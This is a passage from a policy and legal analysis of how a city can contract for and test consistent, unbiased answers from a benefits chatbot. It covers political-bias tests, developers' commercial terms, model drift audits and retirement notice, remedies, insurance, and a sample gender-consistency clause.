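The principles do not specify any of the four parts a tester needs, including the altered feature and the allowed difference. Paired political prompts can supply all four for one kind of bias. For example, the tester might ask a model for one essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise and another arguing that it should not, then compare how well the two essays are argued.

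Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. An AI grader judged whether the model had engaged with both sides equally well, and recorded refusals and how often the model acknowledged opposing views. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. Developers have since replaced these models, but the spread in scores shows that the test can separate good performance from bad.

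Anthropic's evaluation of political bias cannot reliably rank the top few models. It has an average of nine pairs per topic, and a model that is lopsided on one gun control task may well be lopsided on the others. If the correlation between pairs on the same topic is 0.3, the 1,350 pairs provide only about as much information as 400 independent ones, and a difference of 2 points between two models could easily be chance. The grader was also an Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of pairs, which is reassuring, although two AI graders can make the same mistakes.

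Like a flip rate, an even-handedness score can't distinguish an erratic model from one that consistently favors the left. As with gender, a contract would also need to limit the average gap.

Paired prompts also can't detect a slant in the answer to an ordinary question that has no opposite, such as "What causes inflation?" OpenAI's test, from October 2025, covers such questions better. It uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A grader checks each answer for signs of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral wordings and less so on emotionally charged ones, particularly liberal ones. A vendor could therefore report different levels of bias depending on which wordings it tested.

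Equal treatment can conflict with the principle of truth-seeking. A model that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would pass a paired test but fail at truth-seeking. The tester has to separate disputes about values, where the model should help both sides equally, from disputes about facts, where it should follow the evidence. People disagree about which kind of dispute some questions are, and no statistical method can settle that. The contract could list the topics in advance, preferably after people with different political views have reviewed them.

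The benefits chatbot needs a much simpler promise, that a resident's politics won't affect the advice she gets. It doesn't need to write political essays, and the city can instruct it to decline. A tester could add "I volunteer for the local Republican Party" or "I volunteer for the local Democratic Party" to each household description and ask the same question about the housing grant. The right answer depends only on the eligibility rules, so nobody has to decide what neutrality means. The city could use the same 2-point limit as for gender. GSA's drafts focused on the answer's ideology and paid little attention to the person asking.

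### Why "ensure" became "reasonable efforts"

GSA attributes its changes broadly to stakeholders' feedback and a wish to clarify obligations and make the clause commercially workable. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, was more direct, telling Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

A promise to ensure neutrality is technically difficult to keep because it allows no errors. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Even at that rate, a service that answers ten million questions a year could give up to 1,000 biased answers, and a strict reading of the June draft would have made each one a potential breach. A contractor can't honestly promise to give no biased answers, and without a stated margin it can't tell how many are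 allowed.

The company that signs the contract often doesn't control the model. The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles with separate duties, but Jenner & Block observe that contractors would still have had to secure compliance from AI providers with no direct relationship to the government. Some of these providers might not know they were supporting a federal contract. A reseller that cannot retrain a model can only pass the promise on, refuse to sign, or charge for the risk. The final clause requires it to use "best efforts" when it vets subcontractors, which a reseller can do.

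An agency can enforce a promise of effort, but a slanted answer from the chatbot is only evidence of a breach. The agency has to show that the contractor did less than a reasonable company would have done, for example that it ran no bias tests or ignored complaints. A careful contractor can therefore comply even if its chatbot is biased, and a resident who received biased advice is no better off.

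GSA moved from an absolute promise to a promise of effort without trying the middle option, a numerical limit on a named test. A contractor could promise that the average gap on an agreed set of political pairs will stay below 3 points, and the government could check with fresh pairs. This promise would cover less than "neutrality" does, but both sides would know whether the contractor had kept it.

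GSA issued the final clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and plans a formal rulemaking with public comment. Meanwhile, other agencies still apply the original principles. The Energy Department's letter remains in effect until the department replaces it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported new Defense Department guidance on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality on October 23, four days after GSA's clause took effect. A company that sells the same model to GSA and the Energy Department may now owe GSA reasonable efforts and the Energy Department a guaranteed result.

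## What commercial contracts promise and how long a test result lasts

A federal agency can write its own clause, but the city's reseller probably gets its model on the developer's standard business terms. Those terms promise a fair amount about the service but almost nothing about the model's answers. They also let the developer change or withdraw the model, so a test result that was accurate in September may no longer be accurate for the chatbot a year later.

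### What developers promise and disclaim

The table compares the business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026. A later version of OpenAI's agreement, dated January 1, 2026, keeps the same limits on liability, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | Does not use it "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer agrees | "May not train models on Customer Content" |
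| Security | Follows stated security measures and supplies an independent auditor's report once a year on request | Handles data under a separate addendum |
| Quality of answers | Provides the services "as is" | Provides services and outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are "accurate, complete or error-free" |
| Who checks the answers | The customer, who is "solely responsible" | The customer, who must also warn users to check factual claims |
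| Claims by outsiders | Covers intellectual property claims | Covers intellectual property claims |
| Most the developer will usually pay for other losses | What the customer paid in the past 12 months | What the customer paid in the past 12 months |

Customers can also get a promise about uptime, the share of time that a service is available. OpenAI promises 99.9 percent uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, for its Scale Tier, capacity that large customers buy in advance. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, owes its customers a 10 percent credit when monthly uptime falls below 99.9 percent, according to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software contracts. The credit does not cover a model's retirement or a decline in its quality. A chatbot could meet the uptime promise even if it answered every question in Spanish incorrectly.

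Neither developer promises to treat users alike, and neither will defend a customer against a discrimination claim. OpenAI's terms instead require the customer to cover OpenAI's losses from claims related to the customer's application. If a resident sued OpenAI over the benefits chatbot, the reseller might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs.

The limit on damages is also very low for a service like this one. Suppose the chatbot answers 500,000 questions a year and the reseller pays the developer two cents for each. The developer would normally owe at most $10,000, which might not cover the cost of finding the families the chatbot misled. Developers can reasonably defend such limits because they don't write the city's instructions or choose its documents, and two cents a question leaves little money for insurance against a lost housing grant.

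Some customers negotiate better terms. In a 2024 agreement for US government customers, OpenAI agreed not to apply material changes to its policies without the customer's consent. This protected customers from such changes to the rules they had to follow, but not from changes in the model's behavior.

OpenAI gives one performance warranty, that the services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". The warranty's value depends on what OpenAI promises in the documentation.

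### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Anthropic uses in training. A city might reasonably read these documents before choosing a supplier, but they are not normally part of the contract.

Anthropic's terms contain an integration clause, a standard provision that identifies the documents making up the agreement. It names the usage policy, list of supported regions, service-specific terms, data addendum and price page, along with anything else the terms incorporate. It doesn't name the constitution, so a customer who relied on that document would struggle to enforce it as a promise.

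OpenAI's warranty is a little more open to argument. Its *Business Terms*, since replaced, extended the warranty to documentation that OpenAI "otherwise make[s] publicly available", which a customer could have argued included the Model Spec. Under the newer wording, the customer would have to show that "the Documentation" covers a statement of how models should behave.

Even then, the customer would find it hard to prove a breach. Both documents mostly state aims, and a developer can sincerely aim for fair treatment and still train a model that sometimes fails to provide it. Neither document sets an equivalence margin, and the developer can revise both.

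Public statements still have some legal weight. American law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could act against a developer that described its model's behavior in a materially misleading way. The city could not sue under that federal statute, but it might have a claim for misrepresentation if a false statement of fact had persuaded it to sign the contract. Public statements are probably most useful to the city before it signs, when it can turn one it likes into a test and ask the supplier to pass it.

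### How a model changes behind its name

A test result can go out of date in two ways, which Facchini calls version drift and product drift (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026). In version drift, the developer serves the same model differently, for instance by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the developer replaces or removes the model.

Developers acknowledge version drift. OpenAI says it may update the numerical configuration of its servers "a few times a year", which can change the answers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed for each model name. The guarantee does not cover the software that routes requests, filters them for safety and selects the words of the answer, though Anthropic expects updates to this software to cause only minor differences. This wording is more precise but narrower than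 that of Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, which said in October 2025 that models with the same date "do not change".

A new safety filter can change how a chatbot behaves even when the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable from June 12, 2026 until July 1, when the company brought it back with the same weights and a new safety filter, according to Facchini. If such a filter reacted to questions about domestic violence, a benefits chatbot might start refusing to help residents who need emergency housing.

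Product drift is obvious when a developer shuts a model down, because requests fail, but it is easier to miss when the developer redirects requests to another model. Since October 8, 2026, Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini found the redirect in Google's list of changes, but nothing in the model's responses showed it.

A developer can also substitute another model for only some requests. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) describes how, when Fable 5 launched, some of Anthropic's applications sent requests flagged by a safety filter to an older model without telling the user. After a public backlash, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours. A test of ordinary questions would not have detected the substitution.

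### The same audit a year later

To measure how much such changes matter, Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors. Each request gave a model a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, which signaled gender and one of six origins, and in the founder's university. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest a less prestigious university in the same country. Each model judged all 216 profiles 25 times for each pitch.

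Facchini ran the audit three times, on September 14, 2025, on September 14, 2026, and in October 2026, using 248,400 requests in total. The first round covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the later rounds added one from Anthropic.

By the second round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name and through the same route. It received exactly the same prompts as before but showed a different pattern of bias:

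| Effect in GPT-4.1 on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university over less prestigious one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman over man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name over white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university over American one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the amounts varied. In money, the advantage of an elite degree fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. In a joint test of nine such effects, a change at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 0.5 percent of the time. But no single effect had changed significantly once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for multiple comparisons. The 2025 result had probably gone out of date, although the data can't reliably show which part no longer held.

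The newer models from all four original developers also favored elite graduates, but each model's overall pattern of effects differed from its predecessor's. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite graduates 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

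The preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch. When six models judged six different pitches, it was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 model-pitch combinations, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, although the audit result applies only to one model on one date.

An investor may have good reasons to value an elite degree, and Facchini does not call the preference unfair. A gender gap would concern the city more. All 16 runs favored women, by 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations, and the gap rose from 0.19 in DeepSeek's older model to 0.54 in its newer one. A new model could easily breach a limit that the old one met.

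### How far to trust the findings

The evidence for version drift comes from one model. The 2025 responses did not include the name of the model that produced them, so the identification of GPT-4.1 relies on the saved code. Joint tests like this one also tend to give false positives when there are few independent units, in this case 36 names. ChatGPT suggested those names, and Facchini did not check whether people associate them with the intended gender and origin. There were only three names per gender for each origin, so the French advantage could have disappeared partly because of how the model reacted to one or two of them.

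The evidence that successor models differ from their predecessors is stronger, but the old and new models from Google, DeepSeek and Mistral were tested a year apart, so changes in how the developers served them could account for part of the difference.

Some models also varied over much shorter periods. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17, and it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated each run only once, so can't tell a lasting change from ordinary variation. The city should spread its own test over several days, because even thousands of answers collected in one afternoon may not show how a model behaves at other times.

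A model also has far more discretion when it chooses startups than when it applies an income limit. Bias in a benefits chatbot might therefore change less from one version to the next, but the city would have to test that.

### How much notice developers give

Facchini also examined what the five developers and Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models, promise customers about changes. The analysis covers 43 passages from public documentation, policies and contracts as of October 29, 2026. The table shows how much notice each company says it gives before retiring a generally available model, and what it did in a recent case.

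| Company | Stated minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare stated and actual notice in only two cases, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral, and both companies gave half the notice they had promised. But developers have also kept to their notice periods. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and o3 the full six months, and Anthropic gave at least 60 days for every retirement it announced in 2026. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1.

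A developer can also change its notice policy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed only specialized variants as models that might get three months' notice. By November, OpenAI had added image generation models to that group, and on November 10 it gave three months' notice for an image model dated April 2026.

None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. The notice periods appear only in documentation, and every contract let the company change or discontinue the service. One author sorted the passages with a language model's help. Privately negotiated contracts may offer more, but a small reseller is likely to get the public terms.

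OpenAI's agreement lets a customer leave after an update that "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide, which is hardly enough to run a paired test and grade the answers. A wider gap between men and women also probably wouldn't count as reduced functionality. GSA's clause at least requires notice of a change that materially increases bias.

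The notice a customer gets also depends on how they access the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice but left it available through its API for another 11 months (OpenAI, 2026). DigitalOcean, another host, gives 14 days' notice before it retires a model. Microsoft, which was not part of Facchini's analysis, has offered to keep OpenAI's models available for at least 12 months, plus six more for existing customers. That period starts when the model becomes available, so a city that adopts it eight months later has ten months of that period left.

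### Pinning a version

The cheapest way to keep a test result valid for longer is to pin the version, which means requesting one fixed model instead of a general name that the developer redirects to newer ones. Pinning costs nothing extra at first and prevents most unexpected replacements, but it doesn't prevent changes to filters or servers, and it works only until the developer retires the model.

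Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. In another statement, it attributes this to the cost and complexity of keeping models available, which grow roughly in line with the number of models. At that pace, the benefits chatbot would change models at least four times during a five-year contract.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. Its sales team handles pricing, and one city's chatbot may be too small to justify the price. Pinning a model also preserves its faults. If a newer version gives more complete answers in Spanish, residents who use Spanish get less complete answers for as long as the city keeps the old one.

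### Recording which version answered

Facchini recommends labeling every response with the model version that produced it. The deployer could then notice immediately when the version changed. If a version was later found to mislead women about the housing grant, the city would also know which conversations to review. Adding the label should take a developer little effort, but the deployer has to store it with each conversation and protect those records.

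OpenAI already offers something similar, a "system fingerprint", which its *Advanced usage* describes as a code that some responses include so that customers can track changes to the model's configuration. But a new code may mean only that a different server answered. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer who sent four requests to the same older model got one code three times and another once.

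An unchanged label also doesn't prove that a model's behavior is unchanged. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same model name in both of Facchini's 2026 rounds, even though its results shifted. The city still has to run tests, and it needs the record to know when to run them.

### Testing again after a change

New York's hiring law requires an audit every year, but a developer can replace a model the day after one. Facchini argues that changes to the model, including a retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint, should trigger new audits. The city's own changes, such as a new instruction or a revised income limit, should trigger them too.

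Some changes will go unannounced, so the city also needs a small routine test. Suppose it runs 500 pairs a week, with the two cases in each pair differing only in gender, and the flip rate is 13 percent, as in the income test by Pan and colleagues. The test would usually catch a new gap of 5 points but would miss a gap of 2 points about three times in four. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, chance alone would cause two or three false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead to the full test before any claim for breach.

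A supplier given 60 days' notice of a model's retirement has that long to run the full test on the replacement, fix what fails and test again. Keeping the test cases, translations and validated graders ready makes this feasible. The tester should also save the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the model. Even then, an exact repeat may be impossible. For example, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, so a tester who had relied on it would need a new baseline.

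### Running an open-weight model

The city could avoid the developer's schedule by running its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. When Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026, an organization with its own copy could have kept using it. The city would decide when the model changed, and a test result would last until the city changed the system.

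It would also have to leave the surrounding software unchanged, because software may be one reason two copies of the same model answered so differently in the pain-treatment audit. A security update to the server is therefore another reason to repeat the test.

Most of the costs don't depend on how many residents use the chatbot. If a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, running it all year costs about $175,000, compared with $10,000 for the 500,000 two-cent answers in the earlier example. The city would also need engineers, a backup server and its own safety filters, and it would give up the closed models, some of which may answer better. This is hard to justify for one city's chatbot but makes more sense for a state, or for a group of cities that share the server and the test results. Each city would still have to test the chatbot on its own benefit rules.

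## Writing a consistency clause that can be enforced

The developer's standard terms don't guarantee equal treatment, so the city has to write that guarantee into its own contract with the reseller. Few governments do this. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that only about 2.4 percent dealt with fairness or accountability.

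In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency signed a contract for a fraud-detection system without meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. By 2015 the system had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93 percent, so an auditor who reviewed even a small sample of accusations would have noticed the problem.

### The drafting steps

1. Name the configuration. The contract lists the model version, standing instructions, document library, filters, settings and access routes.
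2. Attach the specification. The city's specification becomes an annex, and the contract should say that this annex overrides the supplier's standard terms.
3. Fix the test and the limit. The parties agree on the number of cases, the formula, the confidence level and the graders before anyone sees a result.
4. Test before paying. The city accepts the chatbot, and starts paying for it, only after it passes.
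5. Define the changes that trigger a re-test. Rudzicz (2025), in *Responsible AI by Design*, a lecture on buying AI, suggests a change of base model or a shift in performance above a stated percentage. The first is easier to enforce, because nobody has to run a test to find out whether a test is due.
6. Require logs. Each record should show the date, the model name that came back with the answer, the version of the instructions and the documents that the chatbot used.
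7. Allocate duties among the developer, the reseller and the city.
8. Set the remedies. These come last because each one depends on a result that the earlier steps define.

### What the public templates contain

Public templates supply much of this wording, but some of them limit what a system may do and others only require documents about it.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) come close to setting a measurable requirement. They require the supplier to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and to document accuracy for specific groups. However, the annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy", and no clause limits the gap between groups. If the buyer leaves the annex blank, the supplier must test the system but has no required level of accuracy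 to meet. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the official commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice.

Australia's template has better procedures but a vaguer standard. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* requires the seller to ensure that the system does not discriminate on any protected characteristic and "does not cause harm to any person". No supplier can be sure of keeping such a promise, and the template includes no test for it, although it does recommend monthly uptime of 99.5 percent. The section on acceptance testing is more useful because it has blank lines for the acceptance criteria, where the city could insert its specification, and requires the same tests after every later modification.

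The GovAI Coalition, a network that San José launched in 2023 and that now reaches 900 government agencies, offers American buyers standard clauses on topics such as performance, algorithmic bias, ongoing monitoring and auditing. A city that uses them should check that its bias clause specifies a test and a limit. The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is only a form on which vendors describe their system's purpose, settings and training data. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this form works for vetting AI. As the title suggests, the obvious risk is that a vendor's own account may be marketing.

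The engineering association IEEE (2025) sells a standard for buying AI that covers the process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. It can help a city organize the purchase, but the city still has to decide how large a gap it will accept. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a guide for criminal justice agencies, tells buyers to specify "accuracy, reliability, and consistency requirements". But it also tells them to have vendors propose the metrics, which is as risky as letting a supplier choose the margin.

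The city could reasonably take its acceptance and repair procedures from Australia and its audit rights from the EU, but it has to supply the numbers itself.

### Who owes what

The developer has no contract with the city, so the reseller has to promise how it will respond to what the developer does. It can request a dated model version, check the developer's announcements every day, pass them on by a deadline, and keep a backup model that has already passed the test.

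The reseller may still try to blame the developer. Under the Australian template, a missed service level doesn't count if the cause was outside the seller's reasonable control, and a reseller would probably argue that a developer's redirect qualifies. The city's contract should say that it doesn't. The reseller chose the developer and can prepare a substitute, so it is better placed than the city to carry this risk.

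The city has duties too. It has to supply current eligibility rules, provide caseworkers to grade answers, and staff the phone line the chatbot refers people to. Rudzicz lists putting duties only on the provider as a common contract pitfall. If the city adds a badly worded instruction that creates a gap between men and women, the reseller shouldn't pay for it. The Australian template reduces the seller's fairness duty to the extent that the buyer contributed to the problem.

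To apply such a rule, the parties need to find what caused the gap. The tester can restore the old instructions, documents and model one at a time and repeat the test after each change. If the gap disappears when the old instructions return, the city caused it. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the tester can still rule out the instructions and documents.

Financial terms are harder to negotiate. According to the National Law Review, a vendor may refuse to indemnify a customer for biased answers, but the customer can use that refusal to negotiate duties to detect bias. It also suggests tying the liability cap to the fees, with a multiplier for sensitive uses. The cap should be based on what the city pays the reseller, because the reseller may pay the developer very little.

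### Remedies in stages

The first remedy is repair. In Australia's template, the seller has five days to deliver a "Cure Plan" that gives the root cause, a timetable and any temporary measures. Under the EU clauses, the buyer sets a reasonable period for repairs in its audit report, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default.

A service credit, which is an agreed cut in the price, compensates the city while the fault lasts. It has to be large enough to give the reseller a reason to fix the fault. If a repair costs $15,000 and the credit is $1,000 a month, the reseller saves money by leaving the fault in place for a year. The Australian template lets the buyer claim damages as well, minus any credit it has already received for the same event.

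Suspension protects residents faster than either. The Australian template requires a circuit breaker that stops the whole system, but a city with one chatbot needs a finer control, such as a switch that stops the chatbot from answering eligibility questions about one program.

The last remedy is to leave the supplier. One optional Australian term lets the buyer terminate if the seller misses the same service level three times in six months. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends a short first term, renewal based on performance, and a right to terminate with 60 to 90 days' notice. Kim and Kesari propose the rule "no test, no renewal", which would help most where contracts are long. State AI contracts in one national dataset averaged seven years. The right to leave is of little use unless the buyer can also take its records, test cases and documents to another supplier.

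### Open and secret tests

As with GSA's benchmarks, a supplier that knows the test questions can train for them. But if the city keeps everything secret, the reseller can't tell whether it failed because of its chatbot or because of a badly written test case. Under the Australian template, the buyer can ask the seller to propose an acceptance plan with the input and expected result of every test. A city that approved this plan would let the supplier choose its own tests, so the city should use its right to adopt a different plan.

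One compromise is to publish the test method but keep the test cases hidden until after the result. The city publishes the identity cues, the ranges of income and household size, the scoring rules, the limit and 1,000 practice pairs, then generates new pairs for the real test. If the chatbot shows no gap on the practice pairs and a 6-point gap on the new ones, the reseller has probably tuned it to the practice set. After the result, the reseller sees every case in which the answer changed and can challenge the grading.

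The city can use each hidden case only once, because the questions pass through the reseller's and the developer's servers during the test. Replacement cases are cheap when software generates the households, but expensive when a professional has to translate the cases into Haitian Creole.

The reseller may also worry that the city will swap in harder cases after seeing the answers. The city can address this by sending a cryptographic hash of the test file in advance. The hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the file, and it changes if the file is altered.

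Another option is an independent tester who writes the hidden cases, runs them through the public website and rules on disputes. This costs more, but it protects the reseller from a hostile official and the city from a chatbot tuned to the tests. The city should choose and pay the tester, since one who depends on vendors for work has a reason to be lenient. Under the EU clauses, the buyer pays any auditor it hires and covers the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed in its duties.

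For the benefits chatbot, the city should publish the test method, keep the test cases hidden and have an independent tester run them. It also has to cap the number of attempts, because a chatbot whose true gap is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one test but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

### Insurance that pays when a model misses its target

A small reseller may be unable to pay what a good clause requires, and some insurers already cover this risk. The most specific public terms come from Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer that works with the reinsurer Munich Re. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, the policy covers losses of up to €15 million when a model misses an accuracy target that its supplier has guaranteed to a customer. The policy itself states the target. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting,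 Dennis Bertram, gave three examples:

- a property valuation within 10 percent of the final sale price
- a quality-control system that detects 95 percent of defects
- a fraud tool that identifies at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions

Munich Re calls the structure "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays when a measured value crosses an agreed threshold, so nobody has to prove fault. Bertram said that Munich Re has offered this type of cover since 2018 and has a claims history for it, but he gave no payout figures.

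Other companies sell similar products. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* advertises a warranty that pays for the remedy when an AI system misses a threshold in the contract. One customer, MKIII, used Armilla's insurance to back the accuracy of a model that helps credit unions decide on loans. The startup AIUC combines insurance with certification. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's auditors try to make AI agents fail, leak data or act dangerously, and that the price of coverage depends on the results.

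None of Bertram's examples concerns a gap between groups. Munich Re lists discrimination among the liabilities its AI insurance addresses, but covering a discrimination claim is different from paying automatically when a gap exceeds 5 points. Mosaic also requires past data comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes. A benefits chatbot may have little such data, since the city has no outcomes for people who never applied. The city's own test results could make up for the missing data, so insurance seems more realistic at renewal than at launch.

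The policy pays what the supplier owes under its contract. If the contract contains no credits or damages, the insurer has nothing to cover.

### A model clause for the benefits chatbot

The clause below covers gender. Similar clauses could cover language and wording. "Supplier" means the reseller, and the figures are illustrative.

1. Covered system. This clause covers the chatbot on the City's website and text-message service, with the model version, instructions, documents, filters and settings in Annex A.
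2. Limits. When only the resident's gender changes, as Annex B describes, the share of favorable answers shall differ by no more than 5 percentage points for any program and 2 points over all programs. At least 90 percent of answers shall be correct and complete for men, and at least 90 percent for women. Annex B lists the permitted differences and the limit on the flip rate.
3. Test. An independent Tester, whom the City appoints and pays, shall run 820 unseen pairs for each of ten programs. A program passes if it meets every limit in Annex B and the 90 percent confidence interval for its gap lies entirely within 5 points.
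4. Acceptance. The City owes no fee until every program passes and the chatbot meets the overall limits. Silence is not acceptance.
5. Changes. The Supplier shall report any change to Annex A, including one that the developer makes, within two business days of its announcement or discovery, whichever is earlier. The Tester shall report the result of a re-test within ten business days after that.
6. Records. The Supplier shall store each answer for 12 months with its date, model name, instructions version and source documents.
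7. Repair. If a program does not pass a re-test, the Supplier shall immediately stop the chatbot from telling residents whether they qualify for it, and refer them to City staff. The Supplier shall deliver a repair plan within five business days and pass a new test within 30 days.
8. Payment. If the measured gap itself exceeds the limit, the monthly fee falls by 20 percent until the program passes. The Supplier shall also pay the City's reasonable costs of correcting wrong advice, up to 12 months' fees.
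9. Exit. If the Supplier misses the 30-day deadline, the City may end the contract without charge and receive all records.
10. Responsibility. The developer's acts do not excuse the Supplier. The Supplier owes nothing under item 8 for a gap that the Tester traces to the City's instructions or documents.

Items 7 and 8 have different triggers because chance affects them differently. With ten programs to pass, even a perfectly fair chatbot will fail at least one about a fifth of the time, but it will almost never show a measured gap above 5 points. Bad luck may therefore lead to a second test for the reseller, but it will rarely cost the reseller money.

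### When the developer redirects the model

Suppose the developer announces on a Monday that requests for the chatbot's model now go to a successor. The change isn't visible in the answers, but the reseller reads the announcement and tells the city on Wednesday, within its two-day deadline. The tester generates new pairs and reports two weeks later, on day 17.

Nine programs pass. On the housing grant, the answer changes in 109 of the 820 pairs, with 83 changes against women and 26 in their favor. The measured gap is 7 points, with a confidence interval of 4.9 to 9.0. The reseller objects that the true gap could be just under 5 points. The objection fails because item 3 requires the whole interval to lie within the limit and item 8 depends on the measured gap.

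The reseller must now switch off eligibility answers about the housing grant, and the city must staff the phone line. The chatbot keeps working for the other nine programs. The tester confirms that the city's instructions and documents are the same as in the last test the chatbot passed, so the reseller cannot use item 10 as a defense.

If 20,000 women a year ask about the grant, about 880 have asked since the redirect. If the test cases resemble their situations, about 60 of those women got a less favorable answer than a man would have. The logs don't record gender, so caseworkers have to review every conversation in which the chatbot answered no, including those with men. They can reply to people who texted, but the city can only post a notice for anonymous website users. If caseworkers review 880 conversations at ten minutes each and $40 an hour, the reseller owes about $5,900.

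The reseller delivers its repair plan on day 24 and decides to let an ordinary program apply the income limit. On day 40, the chatbot passes a test with new pairs. If the monthly fee is $20,000, the 20 percent reduction has cost the reseller about $3,100 over 23 days. If the chatbot had failed again and missed the deadline on day 47, the city could have left the contract.

The developer owes the city nothing, and under its standard terms it probably owes the reseller nothing either. The clause's weak point is the 16 days before the result, when residents were already getting unequal advice. The city could shorten that period by requiring the reseller to switch to its backup model as soon as the developer makes a change, although keeping a second model tested would raise the price.

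### Common drafting failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The contract promises "fair" or "unbiased" answers but names no test. | As with the Energy Department's clause, no test result can settle whether there is a breach. |
| A limit has no consequence. | In a sample model card that Rudzicz wrote for teaching, every group should score at least 0.78. Seniors score 0.76, and the card sets no deadline for a repair. |
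| The re-test depends on its own result. | The EU clauses require a new assessment after a change that affects compliance. The supplier says that compliance is unaffected, and nobody can check without a test. |
| Silence counts as acceptance. | Under the Australian template, a buyer that misses the deadline, often 20 business days, has accepted the system. The city's caseworkers may still be grading. |
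| Termination is the only remedy. | The city tolerates a gap because it has no replacement ready. |
| The city copies a foreign clause word for word. | An American contract requires compliance with a European procedure that neither party uses. |

A clause can also be too strict. In *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A city that asks for a zero gap in every language may receive no bids, or only bids from suppliers that don't expect anyone to run the test. Before the tender, the city can check whether its limits are realistic by sending a draft of them and a practice set to several suppliers and asking what each limit would cost.
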